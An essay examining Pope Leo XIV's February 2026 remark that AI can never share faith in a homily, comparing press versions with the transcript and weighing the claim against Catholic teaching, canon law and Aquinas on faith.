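# Pope Leo XIV's claim that AI can never share faith in preaching

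## What Pope Leo told the priests of Rome

Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, met the priests of Rome on 19 February 2026 and asked them to resist the temptation to prepare their homilies with artificial intelligence (AI). He said that the mind loses its abilities if it isn't used and, with more emphasis, that a true homily shares the faith, which AI will never be able to do. AI had interested him from the start of his papacy. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he told the cardinals shortly after his election that he took his name from Leo XIII, the pope who wrote on labour during the first industrial revolution. The remark about homilies fills only a few sentences of a long conversation, but reporters repeated it widely, in versions that differ from one another and from the official text.

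A homily is preaching within the Catholic liturgy, normally on the Bible readings of the day, and at Mass only a bishop, a priest or a deacon may give it. "Faith" has two senses here. Faith as content is what the Church believes, which people can write down in a creed and teach. Faith as act is a person's own believing and trusting in God, which Catholic teaching holds to be both a gift of grace and a free human act.

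### The meeting in the Paul VI Hall

The audience took place on the day after Ash Wednesday, at the start of Lent. The pope is also the bishop of Rome, so he was speaking to his own diocesan clergy, in the Vatican's Paul VI Hall. *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (Leo XIV, 2026) contains his opening public address and the dialogue that followed. The address was about Saint Paul's advice to Timothy to rekindle the gift of God. Leo said that parishes still work on a model that puts the sacraments first and assumes that families and society will pass on the faith. Because they no longer do, he said, proclaiming the Gospel has to come first again. Well before anyone mentioned AI, he raised the subject of preaching by quoting Paul's question about how people are to hear without a preacher.

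The priests asked their questions afterwards, off camera. Cardinal Baldo Reina, who governs the diocese on the pope's behalf, said that many had wanted to ask something, so the organisers had sorted the questions into four, one for each age group. Francesco Melone, whom Leo had ordained the previous May, asked how young priests could reach young people without turning evangelisation into entertainment. Giacomo Pavanello asked about the pastoral challenges of the time, Romano De Angelis about friendship and jealousy among priests, and Tonino Panfili about old age, which led Leo to talk about visiting the sick.

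In his reply to Melone, Leo spoke of "the witness of the priest", an idea he returned to in his remark on homilies. Witness here means speaking about something from one's own experience and living by what one says. Leo said a priest can show young people that friendship with Jesus fills a life only if he lives in that friendship himself.

The Holy See released the dialogue on Friday 20 February, according to Salvatore Cernuzio's *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests* for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Journalists also had accounts from priests who were in the hall, which explains some of the differences in wording.

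### The answer to Giacomo Pavanello

Pavanello, the parish priest of San Gregorio Magno alla Magliana, which has about 40,000 inhabitants, asked about ministry in a secular culture, not about AI. He described a culture that pushes religion to its margins, above all in large cities, and asked how priests could make a difference in it without going back to the patterns of an earlier age. He said that the Gospel has always been inculturated and that priests today probably face a new inculturation. Inculturation means giving the Gospel a form that belongs to a particular people and place, in this case secular Rome. He asked how priests could make sure that their own initiatives help this process and do not hinder it.

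Leo XIV began by admitting he was looking for the answer himself. He said it starts with knowing the community one has to serve. He had lived in Rome for four years in the 1980s, for about twelve from 2000, and for the last three, and each time he returned he found a different city, though the streets and potholes were the same. He had thought about this before visiting a parish in Ostia the previous Sunday. A priest who moves to a new parish, he said, cannot assume that what worked in the old one will work again. He must first get to know the people he wants to love and serve, and this takes effort from the parish council as well as the priest.

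He then turned to artificial intelligence and the internet, which he said arrive even if we do not want them and have entered the lives of priests as well. In an aside, he invited his listeners to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. Muscles die if we do not move them, he said, and the brain needs use too, so priests must exercise their intelligence a little so as not to lose the ability. "But it takes much more than that", he went on, because a true homily is a sharing of the faith, and AI will never be able to share it. He said people want to see the priest's own faith, his experience of having known and loved Christ and the Gospel, and that priests must cultivate this continuously.

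They cultivate it by praying, which for Leo meant spending time with God: listening to scripture, praying the psalms, saying honestly what weighs on the heart and asking what God wants. He distinguished this from rushing through the breviary, the book of daily prayers that priests recite. He wasn't objecting to phones, since he mentioned that he carries the breviary on his own. A priest who lives this way can offer "something that is not ours".

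In his remark about TikTok, Leo said that people on the internet often offer themselves, and take their followers and likes as proof that they have something to say. He called this a deception. "It is not you", he told the priests, and if they are not passing on the message of Jesus Christ, perhaps they are making a mistake. He had made a similar point to the priests of Madrid in a letter of 28 January, which appears in the Holy See's official gazette, *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026). He wrote that a priest does not live to put himself on show or to hide, and that in the sacraments he is the channel and not the source.

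Leo told the priests that people want to see *their* faith, then said a minute later that what they offer is not theirs. There is some tension between these statements, but it eases if one separates the act of believing from what is believed. The priest must believe for himself, while the message comes to him from Christ through the Church. On this reading, a priest can do what Leo asked by repeating very old doctrine that he has prayed over and lived by. He does not need to be original, and mainly displaying his own personality would not meet the request, however gifted a performer he is.

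### The muscle argument and the faith argument

Leo's comparison with muscles concerns the priest's skill. He predicts that a priest who stops thinking his homilies through will gradually lose the ability to do so. He offered only an analogy, which is fair enough in a conversation, but the claim can be tested like any other claim about how people gain and lose abilities. It isn't specific to religion or to AI. It would apply equally to a lawyer who lets a machine write her briefs and to a priest who reads out other men's homilies from a book. Leo asked for intelligence to be exercised "a little", so a priest who studies hard all week could reply that his mind gets plenty of exercise without writing the Sunday homily.

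He had expressed the same worry a month earlier, in a message of 24 January that the Holy See Press Office (2026) published in Italian. He warned that AI could erode people's cognitive, emotional and communicative capacities and turn them into passive consumers of "pensieri non pensati" (thoughts that nobody has thought). He was also concerned for the people who listen to priests. Later in the Rome dialogue, he recalled a priest who told him that he had not opened a book since leaving the seminary. The Pope said this was sad, both in itself and for the faithful who have to listen to "God knows what".

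The argument from faith concerns what a homily is, and it would stand even if the comparison with muscles failed completely. Imagine a priest who lets AI write for him for twenty years and stays as sharp as ever. Leo would still object. In outline his reasoning runs:

1. To give a true homily is to share the faith.
2. AI will never be able to share the faith.
3. So AI will never be able to give a true homily.

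The word "never" suggests that he did not have the quality of the text in mind, since texts can improve. The word "true" leaves room for something that sounds like a homily but is not one. In the January message he had said that the question he cared about was what human beings can do, not what the machine can or will be able to do. In February he did make a prediction about the machine, but he turned straight back to the priest and the parish.

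We have to infer what he meant by sharing the faith from the surrounding sentences. He was talking about faith as act when he spoke of "your faith" and explained it as an experience of knowing and loving Christ, and about faith as content when he said that priests must transmit the message of Jesus Christ. His phrase therefore covers both, but his argument depends on faith as act. A language model can correctly summarize Catholic doctrine, so the second step would be very hard to defend if sharing the faith meant only passing on content.

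Leo's conclusion also does not by itself support his advice. He warned priests against *preparing* homilies with AI, but usually the AI only writes a draft, and a priest, who does have faith, delivers it. The advice needs a further premise, for instance that a priest begins sharing his faith when he writes the homily, or that words which did not come from his experience cannot show that experience to anyone. Leo's remark about what people want to see suggests a premise of this kind, but he did not state it.

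### The wording, in Italian and in the press

Leo spoke Italian, and the transcript in the Holy See's gazette keeps the loose grammar of speech. The key sentence starts as "because to give a true homily, which is sharing the faith", breaks off, and starts again with AI as its subject. The official English translation keeps the break. In his Vatican News report, Cernuzio smoothed the sentence into a plain definition and made several other small changes.

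| Italian transcript | Official English | Vatican News report |
|---|---|---|
| "Tra parentesi" (in parentheses) | "Incidentally" | left out |
| "ci vuole molto di più" | "it takes much more than that" | replaced by "Moreover" |
| "condividere la fede" | "share the faith" | "share faith" |
| "Questa è la parte più importante" | "This is the most important part" | left out |
| "e il suo Vangelo" | "and his Gospel" | left out |
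| "qualcosa che non è nostro" | "something that is not ours" | "something different" |
| "inganno" | "deception" | "illusion" |

Some of these are harmless. Italian puts an article before abstract nouns where English often does not, so "la fede" can mean faith in general or *the* faith, the body of what Catholics believe. An English translator has to choose between "share the faith", which leans towards the content, and "share faith", which leans towards the act.

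Other changes lose more of Leo's meaning. Without "it takes much more than that", a reader cannot tell that Leo ranked his two reasons. "Something different" loses the point of the TikTok passage, which was that the priest's message does not belong to him. Leaving out the phrase about the most important part also matters. In the Italian, a colon links that phrase to the parish and the people who want to see the priest's faith. If the transcriber was right to put a colon there, Leo gave the most importance to what priests must show, and less to what machines cannot do.

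The word "inculturated" has also caused confusion. In the official English, Leo speaks of offering "a service that is, let's say inculturated", in the parish where the priest works. The Italian adjective, "inculturato", is masculine, so it describes "servizio" (service) and not "esperienza" (experience), which is feminine. The experience is that of having known and loved Christ. The sentence's "if" leads to no proper consequence, but the sentence makes sense as a reply to Pavanello. He had asked about inculturation, and Leo answered that a ministry at home in its parish needs a priest whose faith the people there can see. The National Catholic Reporter, working from Vatican News, put a full stop in the middle of the sentence, which obscures the connection between the service and the experience. A handout that credits the words to Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese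 of Rome*, reproduces the official English of the AI paragraph accurately but omits Pavanello's question, so a reader who has only the handout cannot know why inculturation comes up.

Accounts from inside the hall focused on the comparison with muscles. A priest who was there told ACI Stampa, an Italian Catholic news agency, that the Pope had invited them to use their brains more, and not AI, for homilies. Marco Mancini's (2026) report, *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*, relies on this priest's account and does not mention sharing the faith. L'Unione Sarda's *The Pope to Roman priests*, which also draws on people present, reports that the Pope made the remark "jokingly but not entirely", a tone that a transcript would not show. The newspaper also reports him saying that the brain dies without use, whereas in the official text the muscles die and the intelligence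 risks losing an ability.

News outlets varied in how strongly they reported the remark. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons and TikTok Fame* called it a "directive" and mentioned ChatGPT, which Leo did not name. Abdul Moeed (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against Using AI to Write Sermons*, put a command not to rely on AI in quotation marks, though the transcript contains no such sentence. Digital Watch's headline, *Pope Leo XIV calls for responsible AI use in homilies*, suggests that he approved of AI in homilies within limits, when he had asked priests to resist it. CTV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing* opened with his comments about the brain, as many reports did, but was about right in saying that he "advised against" using AI.

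### The authority of the remark

Leo's remark was advice. He made it as an aside and phrased it as an invitation, saying in Italian "faccio l'invito" ("I make the invitation"). He announced no law, attached no penalty and defined no doctrine. He was speaking as a bishop to the clergy of his own diocese.

The text appears in the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, where the Holy See also publishes laws, but that is little evidence that it is an order. The same issue, of 6 March 2026, includes Leo's jokes with a community of Salesian priests, with the laughter marked in brackets. The issue opens with an actual order, a chirograph (a short document over the pope's signature) that abolishes the committee for World Children's Day. There Leo writes "dispongo", I order, and declares that the decision has immediate and lasting force despite any provision to the contrary. His words on homilies include no such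 language. The Holy See's web page *Speeches 2026 February* (2026) lists the meeting, while encyclicals, apostolic letters and *motu proprio* documents (decrees that a pope issues on his own initiative) have their own sections of the website.

A priest in Rome who asks a chatbot for help with a homily therefore goes against his bishop's express wish, but he breaks no rule that Leo laid down that morning. Priests elsewhere received no instruction, but Leo's reason would apply to them too, because it is a claim about what any true homily is. Leo also did not specify what he meant by "prepare", which could mean having a machine write the whole text, asking it for an outline, or checking a date with it.

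## What Church teaching says a homily is

Leo XIV told his priests that a true homily shares the faith. The main Catholic documents on preaching don't define a homily in those words, but by what it is about, where it belongs in the Mass and who may give it. Popes and bishops have written a great deal about the preacher's own faith, but mostly when advising him on preparation. The documents therefore support Leo well if he was describing good preaching, but less clearly if he was defining a homily.

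In *Verbum Domini*, his letter on the Bible in the life of the Church, Benedict XVI (2010) passed on three questions that a synod of bishops wanted preachers to keep in mind: what the day's readings mean, what they mean for the preacher personally, and what he should say to his community in its concrete situation. Most of the requirements in the other documents likewise concern the text, the preacher or the parish.

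### The text

For many centuries the sermon at Mass was often a moral or doctrinal instruction with little connection to the rest of the service, according to the Congregation for Divine Worship's *Homiletic Directory* (2014), a Vatican handbook that Pope Francis approved. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, changed this with *Sacrosanctum Concilium* (1963), its constitution on worship. Article 35 treats the sermon as part of the service and says it should draw mainly on scripture and the liturgy and proclaim what God has done to save people. Article 52 describes the homily as explaining the mysteries of the faith and the principles of Christian life from the sacred text, over the course of the year. Both articles are about the content of the faith, and neither mentions the preacher's own beliefs.

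Canon 767 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* repeats article 52 almost word for word. Under canon 760, preachers must present the mystery of Christ completely and faithfully, and under canon 769 they must fit Christian doctrine to their listeners and to the needs of the times. A bishop could check most of this from the text of a homily without knowing who wrote it, though he would need to know the parish to judge whether the homily suits its listeners.

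According to the Congregation, the preacher uses the homily to explain the day's readings and prayers through Christ's death and resurrection, then leads the people towards the Eucharist, the rite in which Catholics believe they receive Christ's body and blood. He may close with how they can carry this into the week. A homily is not a talk on an unrelated topic, a detailed study of a biblical passage or a catechism lesson, and the preacher's personal witness should not take up the time, though all of these can be elements of a homily.

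The Congregation granted that personal stories can move people deeply, but it wanted the homily to express what the whole Church believes, with the preacher's own life as an illustration at most. A priest who heard Leo say that people want to see his faith, and who then talked about himself for ten minutes, would be going against both the directory and Leo's own point that the message is not the priest's.

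### The rule about who may give it

Canon 767 reserves the homily to "a priest or deacon". Vladimir Filo, a canon lawyer, explained that this includes bishops because the Latin word used for priest, *sacerdos*, covers both priests and bishops. A later Vatican instruction, which the clergy website ePriest quotes, extends the ban on lay preaching within Mass to seminarians, theology students and pastoral assistants.

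The homily belongs to the ordained because it is part of the Church's worship, closely bound to what happens at the altar. The Congregation did not base the rule on the clergy having greater faith or knowledge. It acknowledged that well-trained lay leaders can give "solid instruction and moving exhortation", and wanted parishes to make room for this in other settings. A catechist whose faith the whole parish admires may share it in the church hall, in both act and content, without giving a homily, so a homily must involve more than sharing the faith.

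Filo (1999), in *Homily as a Specific Duty of Ordained Persons*, took this further. He argued that canon 767 is more than a disciplinary rule, because it fixes the elements without which there is no homily at all. He set them out using the traditional scheme of four causes:

- **Form:** the homily is part of the liturgy.
- **Agent:** an ordained man gives it.
- **Matter:** it contains the mysteries of faith and the norms of Christian living, drawn from the sacred text.
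- **Purpose:** it expounds these, and Filo understood this as an act of worship, not as education or the transmission of knowledge.

A bishop can waive many Church rules for good reason, but in Filo's view he cannot waive this one to let a lay person give the homily, because that would change what a homily is. The preacher's personal faith is not one of the four elements.

The canon requires the person giving a homily at Mass to be ordained. A computer program cannot be ordained, so it cannot give a homily, however good its text. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of faith. But neither this canon nor those around it specify who must write the homily, so a priest who delivers one drafted by AI still meets the ordination requirement.

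### The preacher

In his address that morning, before taking questions, Leo quoted two of Saint Paul's questions from Romans 10. In the full passage, verses 14 to 17, Paul argues that people cannot call on God unless they believe in him, cannot believe in someone they have never heard of, and cannot hear without a preacher. Nor can anyone preach unless he is sent. Paul admits that not everyone who heard the Gospel obeyed it, and concludes that faith comes from hearing, and hearing through the word of Christ.

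Leo's use of Romans 10 stopped at the preacher, which suited an address on why proclaiming the Gospel must come first. In this passage, Paul explains how the hearer comes to believe. He says that the preacher must be sent but does not say in these verses that the preacher must believe, though he probably took it for granted. Romans 10 therefore supports the need for preachers more strongly than it supports the claim that a preacher's own faith makes his words a homily.

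Two later Church documents quote verse 17 of the passage for different purposes. *Presbyterorum Ordinis* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's decree on priests, uses it to explain why preaching is a priest's primary duty, and stresses that priests rely "not on their own wisdom" because they teach the word of Christ. Francis quoted it in *Evangelii Gaudium*, his 2013 letter on proclaiming the Gospel, while describing the homily as heart-to-heart communication. He wrote there that dialogue enriches people through "persons who share themselves", which is about as close as the older documents come to Leo's language of sharing.

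Paul VI and Francis both taught that preaching requires personal witness. In article 41 of *Evangelii Nuntiandi* (1975), Paul VI wrote that people today listen "more willingly to witnesses than to teachers", and that when they do listen to teachers, it is because the teachers are also witnesses. The line was a favourite of his and later popes have quoted it, according to the Catholic University of America's *More willingly to witnesses than to teachers*. Article 76 contains three questions that Francis repeated in a talk published by Opus Dei: do you believe what you proclaim, do you live what you believe, and do you preach what you live? In the same series of talks, Agenzia Fides reports, Francis said that witness also includes "professed faith", so a decent life alone would not be enough for him.

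Benedict XVI wanted the preacher to be the first to hear the word he proclaims. He quoted Saint Augustine, a fifth-century bishop, who called a man barren if he preaches God's word outwardly without hearing it inwardly. Francis offered a method in which the preacher lets the text affect him before he prepares what he will say. The preacher might ask God in prayer, for example, what in his life God wants to change through the reading, and consider what troubles him about it. Francis also recommended *lectio divina*, a monastic practice of reading, meditating, praying and contemplating. A priest can use a commentary to learn what a passage meant to its first readers, but he cannot learn what troubles him about it from a commentary, a colleague or a chatbot.

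Francis summed up this kind of preaching in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian: "communicating to others what one has contemplated". In the passage it comes from (*Summa Theologiae* II-II, question 188, article 6), Aquinas compared religious orders to determine which kind of life ranks highest. He argued that teaching and preaching that flow from the fullness of contemplation surpass contemplation alone, just as giving light to others is better than merely shining. Aquinas had a stake in the answer because he belonged to the Dominicans, an order founded for preaching.

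Aquinas's phrase fits the two senses of faith rather well. The preacher hands on *contemplata*, the things he has contemplated, which can be entirely traditional, but he cannot hand on his own act of contemplating them. Aquinas was ranking ways of life, however, and did not say that a sermon without contemplation behind it fails to be a sermon.

The Council referred to the next article of the same question in the *Summa* when it discussed what preaching does for priests themselves. The bishops wrote that as priests look for better ways to teach others, they will come to understand "the unfathomable riches of Christ" better. This is a religious counterpart to Leo's comparison with muscles, but it goes further. On the Council's account, a priest who stops composing his homilies loses both an ability and one of the ordinary ways his own faith would have grown, though nobody in the church would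 notice the second loss on a given Sunday.

### The people in front of him

Church authorities have objected to generic preaching for at least sixty years. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council told priests not to explain God's word "in a general and abstract way" but to apply it to the particular circumstances of life. Benedict XVI repeated in *Sacramentum Caritatis* that generic and abstract homilies should be avoided. He asked clergy to relate the readings to the sacrament they were celebrating and to the life of the community.

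Francis wrote about this at greater length. He called the homily the touchstone of a pastor's closeness to his people, and he wanted the preacher to contemplate them as well as the word. He said a preacher should speak their "mother culture" as a parent speaks a child's mother tongue, and should never answer questions that nobody asks. Francis also wrote of "inculturated preaching", so the unusual word in Leo's reply to Giacomo Pavanello had a precedent in a document most of the priests in the hall would have known. The Congregation therefore advised preachers to start preparing several days ahead, so that events in the parish and in wider society can shape what they say.

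These requirements fall partly between the other two kinds. A parish secretary could write down many of the relevant facts, such as the factory that closed or the child who died, and a priest could type them into a chatbot. But Francis also described a spiritual sensitivity for reading God's message in events, which he distinguished from finding something interesting to say. The preacher needs to know the facts about his people and to judge in prayer what they mean for them.

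| Source | The text | The preacher | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 1963 (35, 52) | Scripture, liturgy, God's saving works | Exactitude and fidelity in the task | No requirement in these articles |
| Council, 1965 (4, 13) | The word of Christ | Readiness to receive the word himself | Their particular circumstances |
| Code of Canon Law | Complete and faithful doctrine | Ordination, for a homily | Their condition and the needs of the times |
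| Paul VI (41, 76) | The Gospel he proclaims | Belief, and a life that matches it | Their readiness to listen to witnesses |
| Benedict XVI (59) | What the readings are saying | Hearing the word first | Their concrete situation |
| Francis (135–159) | The main message of the passage | Prayer, and being moved by the word | Their language, questions and culture |
| Congregation | Readings and prayers in the light of Christ's death and resurrection | Prayer, and belief that hearers can sense | Their needs, as a source of inspiration |

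### What was new in February 2026

Little of what Leo asked of priests was new. Paul VI had asked preachers whether they believed what they proclaimed. Francis, quoting Paul VI, wrote that people thirst for authenticity and want to hear about a God whom the preacher knows. Leo's warning about priests who offer themselves on TikTok also has a parallel in Francis, who cited St Paul's words "what we preach is not ourselves, but Jesus Christ as Lord".

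Leo's definition was stricter than those of earlier popes, however. They described the preacher's faith across many paragraphs of advice, while Leo made it part of the meaning of the word "homily", or at least of "true homily". The older documents criticize preachers who skip their prayers, use seminary jargon or go on too long, but those men could do better. Leo used his definition to exclude AI, which in his view could never share faith.

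None of the documents in the table was written with a machine that writes in mind, though preachers were expected to use other people's work. The Congregation told them to consult commentaries and dictionaries, and thought that published reflections on the Sunday readings could be of great help. The second half of its directory consists of suggestions for particular Sundays and feasts, with the caution that "These are not sample homilies". The Congregation seems to have assumed that a preacher would use such material to compose his own homily. It had no reason to say whether the composing mattered in its own right, since the only alternative was to borrow another person's text.

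At least one Catholic extended this teaching to AI before Leo did. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, a specialist in Catholic liturgy argued from the same papal documents that preachers speak out of personal reflection, and that true preaching is not possible without "embodied human awareness". According to the article, the Church always regarded preaching as a human activity grounded in faith. That reasonably summarizes what Catholics assumed, but until recently nobody had a reason to state explicitly that a preacher must be human.

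### Part of the definition, or part of doing it well

Several passages suggest that the preacher's faith is part of what makes something a homily. The introduction to the Lectionary, the book of readings for Mass, requires the homily to be "truly the fruit of meditation". The Congregation calls it an act of worship and a hymn of gratitude, and it is hard to see how a man could worship a God he does not believe in. It also lists inviting the Holy Spirit "in faith" as "essential" for the preacher. Francis called a preacher who never takes time to pray with the word "a false prophet, a fraud, a shallow impostor". Since a false prophet is not a prophet, these words describe someone who is not really a preacher, rather than one who preaches badly.

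Most of these passages prove less in context than they seem to on their own. The Lectionary asks for the fruit of meditation in the same sentence that asks for the homily to be carefully prepared and neither too long nor too short. A homily that is too long is still a homily, so one that lacks meditation may be too. The Congregation's list of essentials follows a remark that one need not be a great orator to be an *effective* homilist, so "essential" most naturally means essential for being effective. Francis insults the preacher but does not say that the parish heard no homily, and Augustine's barren preacher is still preaching. The passage about worship is the hardest to explain away, though the worship at Mass belongs to the whole Church and not only to the person speaking.

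Canon law also supports the weaker reading. Canon 767 requires a homily at every Sunday Mass with a congregation, unless there is a grave cause to omit it. It makes no exception for a priest who has lost his faith. If faith as act were part of the definition, such a priest would break the law every week while appearing to keep it, and his parishioners could never be sure that they had heard a homily. The Church has long experience of preachers who lack faith, and it could have mentioned belief in the canon if it had wanted to make it a condition.

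Two further texts fit this reading but don't settle the matter. The Council held that God's grace can work through unworthy ministers, though God usually chooses those who are more open to him. That passage concerns holiness, which is different from belief. Francis quoted an older statement that the "greater or lesser degree" of a minister's holiness has a real effect on the proclamation of the word. Since holiness comes in degrees, it probably affects how good the preaching is rather than whether preaching has taken place.

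On balance, the documents make the preacher's faith a serious duty and a standard for his preaching, but not a condition for a homily to exist. Similarly, someone who promises without meaning it has still made a promise, but he has failed by a standard that belongs to promising itself, and it would be odd to call his sincerity optional. Leo's word "true" can carry this sense. If a true homily is one that does what the Church wants a homily to do, which in the documents means sharing faith both as content and as act, then they strongly support him. They do not support the stricter claim that words without personal faith behind them are no homily at all.

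These texts also supply part of the premise missing from Leo's advice, which would connect what AI cannot do to what a priest should not do with it. Francis wanted the preacher to encounter the word before deciding what to say, and the Congregation wanted him to compose "in a context of prayer". A priest who has prayed over the readings since Tuesday with his parishioners in mind, and on Friday asks a chatbot to put his notes in order, has done most of what these texts require. He would be at fault only on quite a strict reading of "compose". If he instead requests a finished text on Saturday night and reads it out on Sunday, he has done almost none of it. Francis's 2013 judgement, made before such tools existed, would then apply to him: a preacher who does not prepare is "dishonest and irresponsible with the gifts he has received".

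## The argument that a machine cannot share faith

Leo XIV gave his reason for keeping AI out of homilies in one broken sentence, and he left some of the reasoning out, as people do when they talk. With the gaps filled, the argument runs:

1. A true homily shares the preacher's faith.
2. That faith is an experience of knowing and loving Christ.
3. A person can share as a witness only what he has.
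4. AI has no experience of knowing and loving Christ.
5. So AI cannot give a true homily.

In February 2026 Leo XIV stated the first two steps, although he spoke first of "the faith" and referred to the priest's own faith only in the next sentence. He also stated the core of the conclusion, that AI will never be able to share the faith. His listeners had to supply the premise about witness and the premise about what AI lacks. He stated much of the premise about what AI lacks in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter.

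The argument assumes that one can share only what one has. This is true of witness but not of information, since a geography teacher can share facts about Antarctica without having been there. The argument therefore works only if a true homily must involve witness as well as content. A Catholic who thinks a homily needs only sound doctrine and an ordained speaker will reject the argument before it gets to AI.

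### Faith as a gift and a free act

Leo described faith as an experience, but Catholic doctrine usually defines it differently. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, describes faith as a supernatural virtue that God infuses in a person. People cannot produce it by study or effort, and the Holy Spirit must move the heart before they can exercise it. Believing is still "an authentically human act", in which the will, moved by God through grace, directs the intellect to accept what God has revealed as true.

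Faith requires an act of will because the evidence does not settle the matter. Believers accept a doctrine such as the Trinity on God's authority, without being able to see for themselves that it is true. Catholics therefore hold that faith must be free and that nobody may force another person into it. The Vatican's catechism compares faith with the trust between a man and a woman who marry. Each relies on the other's promise, though neither can check in advance that the other will keep it.

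None of this mentions feelings. The same catechism says that people often live their faith in darkness, and that suffering and injustice can seem to contradict what they believe. A priest who has felt nothing in prayer for years may still have faith. If Leo meant a warm feeling by "experience", he would be excluding some of the people the Church regards as its strongest believers, such as Mother Teresa, whose letters describe decades of spiritual emptiness.

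"Experience" makes more sense as a personal history of praying, doubting, receiving forgiveness and carrying on. Leo's advice about getting to know a parish before serving it supports this reading. He seems to have thought that knowing Christ, like knowing a parish, is closer to knowing a neighbour than to knowing facts about one.

Leo went a little beyond faith in the strict sense when he added "loved". Catholic theologians distinguish living faith, in which a person believes and also loves God, from "lifeless" faith, in which a person still believes but no longer loves God above everything else. Lifeless faith is real faith and still comes from grace. Leo was describing living faith, so a priest who believes but has stopped loving God would fall short of what Leo asked for.

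Demons are a more extreme example of why correct belief is not enough. In the 1947 English edition of *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas asked whether demons have faith, because the Letter of James in the New Testament states that the devils "believe and tremble". He answered that in one sense they do. If a prophet makes a prediction and raises a dead person as a sign, a witness may be certain that God is speaking, even though the prediction remains unproved. Similarly, demons have seen so many signs that they recognise that the Church's teaching comes from God. They accept, for example, that there are three persons in God without being able to see how.

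The demons' belief does them no credit, since the signs and their own natural intelligence compel it, and they dislike the signs for being so clear. Aquinas concluded that their faith is not a gift of grace. He held that the faith God gives includes "a certain affection for the good", even when that faith is lifeless. A demon could therefore pass any examination in theology and still lack the faith that Catholics hope to receive, because its beliefs are correct and well grounded but it feels no attraction to what it believes.

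On the usual Catholic view, a demon is also closer to faith than a language model is, because the demon at least believes something. If a powerful mind with accurate beliefs can lack faith, then a model's ability to explain the creed accurately is very weak evidence that it has faith. This does not prove that the model lacks faith.

Aquinas made a related point about heretics. He argued that a man who obstinately rejects one article of faith but accepts all the others has only opinions about the rest, because he has chosen them by his own judgement instead of trusting God as their source. Such a person "holds that which is of faith otherwise than by faith". Whether a belief is an act of faith therefore depends on the reason for holding it. A model produces the words of the creed because its training and prompt make those words likely, so even if this counted as belief, it would not be held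 for the right reason. However, many people also recite the creed mainly because they grew up with it, and an outsider cannot always tell whether someone recites it out of trust in God.

### The same words from two speakers

Suppose a language model writes this passage on forgiveness and a screen beside the altar displays it: "God forgives anyone who turns back to him, however serious the sin, and he asks those he has forgiven to forgive others." A priest who years ago did something shameful, confessed it and received forgiveness speaks the same words from the pulpit.

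The AI-written sentence on the screen accurately gives the parish the content of the faith. In a limited sense, it also gives them other people's witness. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, acknowledges that AI learns from data that include "recorded human experiences". The sentence may draw partly on Saint Augustine's *Confessions* and on the words of thousands of anonymous penitents. But nobody can trace it to any of them, and none of them is in the church to answer for it.

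The priest passes on the same content, but he also vouches for it. A parishioner can ask him afterwards how he knows. She can also watch how he treats the organist who insulted him, and he has something to lose if she finds that he never forgives anyone. The passage describes what God does, and by preaching it the priest implies that God has done it for him, even if he never mentions his own case.

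On the Catholic account, however, the priest cannot hand over his own act of believing as he could a fact. According to paragraph 166 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, in Catholic Culture's online edition, nobody gives himself faith, yet each believer receives it from others and should hand it on. Both can be true if God gives the faith and other people help with their teaching, example and prayers. The catechism calls each believer a link in a great chain and describes believers as supporting one another by their own faith. As an act, "sharing the faith" is probably best understood as this kind of support, in which the priest's believing helps another person to believe.

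The two speakers used the same words, so a transcript would not show the difference between them. A visitor who had never met the priest might not notice it either, and might be just as impressed by a fraud with a good voice. Leo's remark that people want to *see* the priest's faith makes most sense for people who see the priest often. They can learn little about his faith from ten minutes in the pulpit, compared with several years of funerals, hospital visits and parish meetings.

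Some Protestant preachers made a similar argument three years before Leo. *ChatGPT is coming for religion* (Crary, 2023), an Associated Press report, quoted a blog post by Mike Glenn, a Baptist pastor in Tennessee. Glenn predicted that AI would never preach a decent sermon, because congregations look for evidence that the pastor "has been with Jesus", while AI always has to take "someone else's words for it". Hershael York, who teaches preaching at a Baptist seminary in Kentucky, told Crary that great preachers draw on their own grief and suffering, and that he didn't think anyone could get this "by proxy".

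Glenn also wrote that the gospel is "the evidence of a changed life", which answers much of the obvious objection that all Christians take someone else's word for what they believe. None of them saw the resurrection, and the Catholic catechism itself teaches that people believe on authority. But a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word can report after a year what it did for her. A model trained on every medical record in the country would have far more information about the medicine, but no experience of taking it to report.

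If the argument succeeds, it shows that a chatbot would not be sharing a faith of its own, but the chatbot's words could still lead someone to believe. Augustine wrote that his conversion came when he read a passage of Saint Paul in a book, and the page he read had no faith. Catholics think that God gives faith, and they have no reason to suppose that he cannot give it through a printed page or a chatbot's answer.

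### What AI lacks

In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo denied that AI has experiences, a body or inner growth. In paragraph 100 he added that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. These denials fill the largest gap in the February remark. If AI has no experiences, it has never known or loved anyone, and without inner growth it has no conversion to look back on. The point about relationships matters because Leo treats faith as friendship with Christ and wants preachers to know the people in front of them.

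The fullest Vatican argument for these denials is in *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued in January 2025, before Leo became pope. The departments objected to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. Researchers who follow the mathematician Alan Turing call a machine intelligent if nobody can tell its answers from a person's, regardless of how it produced them. For the Vatican departments, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and the capacity for moral and religious life. They concluded that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

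They also contrasted a child's mind, which grows over years through her senses, other people and what happens to her, with a model, which learns by computation over large sets of data. The Vatican listed "an illness, an embrace of reconciliation, and even a simple sunset" as examples of what people can learn from. The embrace of reconciliation is close to the case of the forgiven priest. A model can have read ten thousand descriptions of reconciliation, but according to the note, no amount of data measures up to experiencing it.

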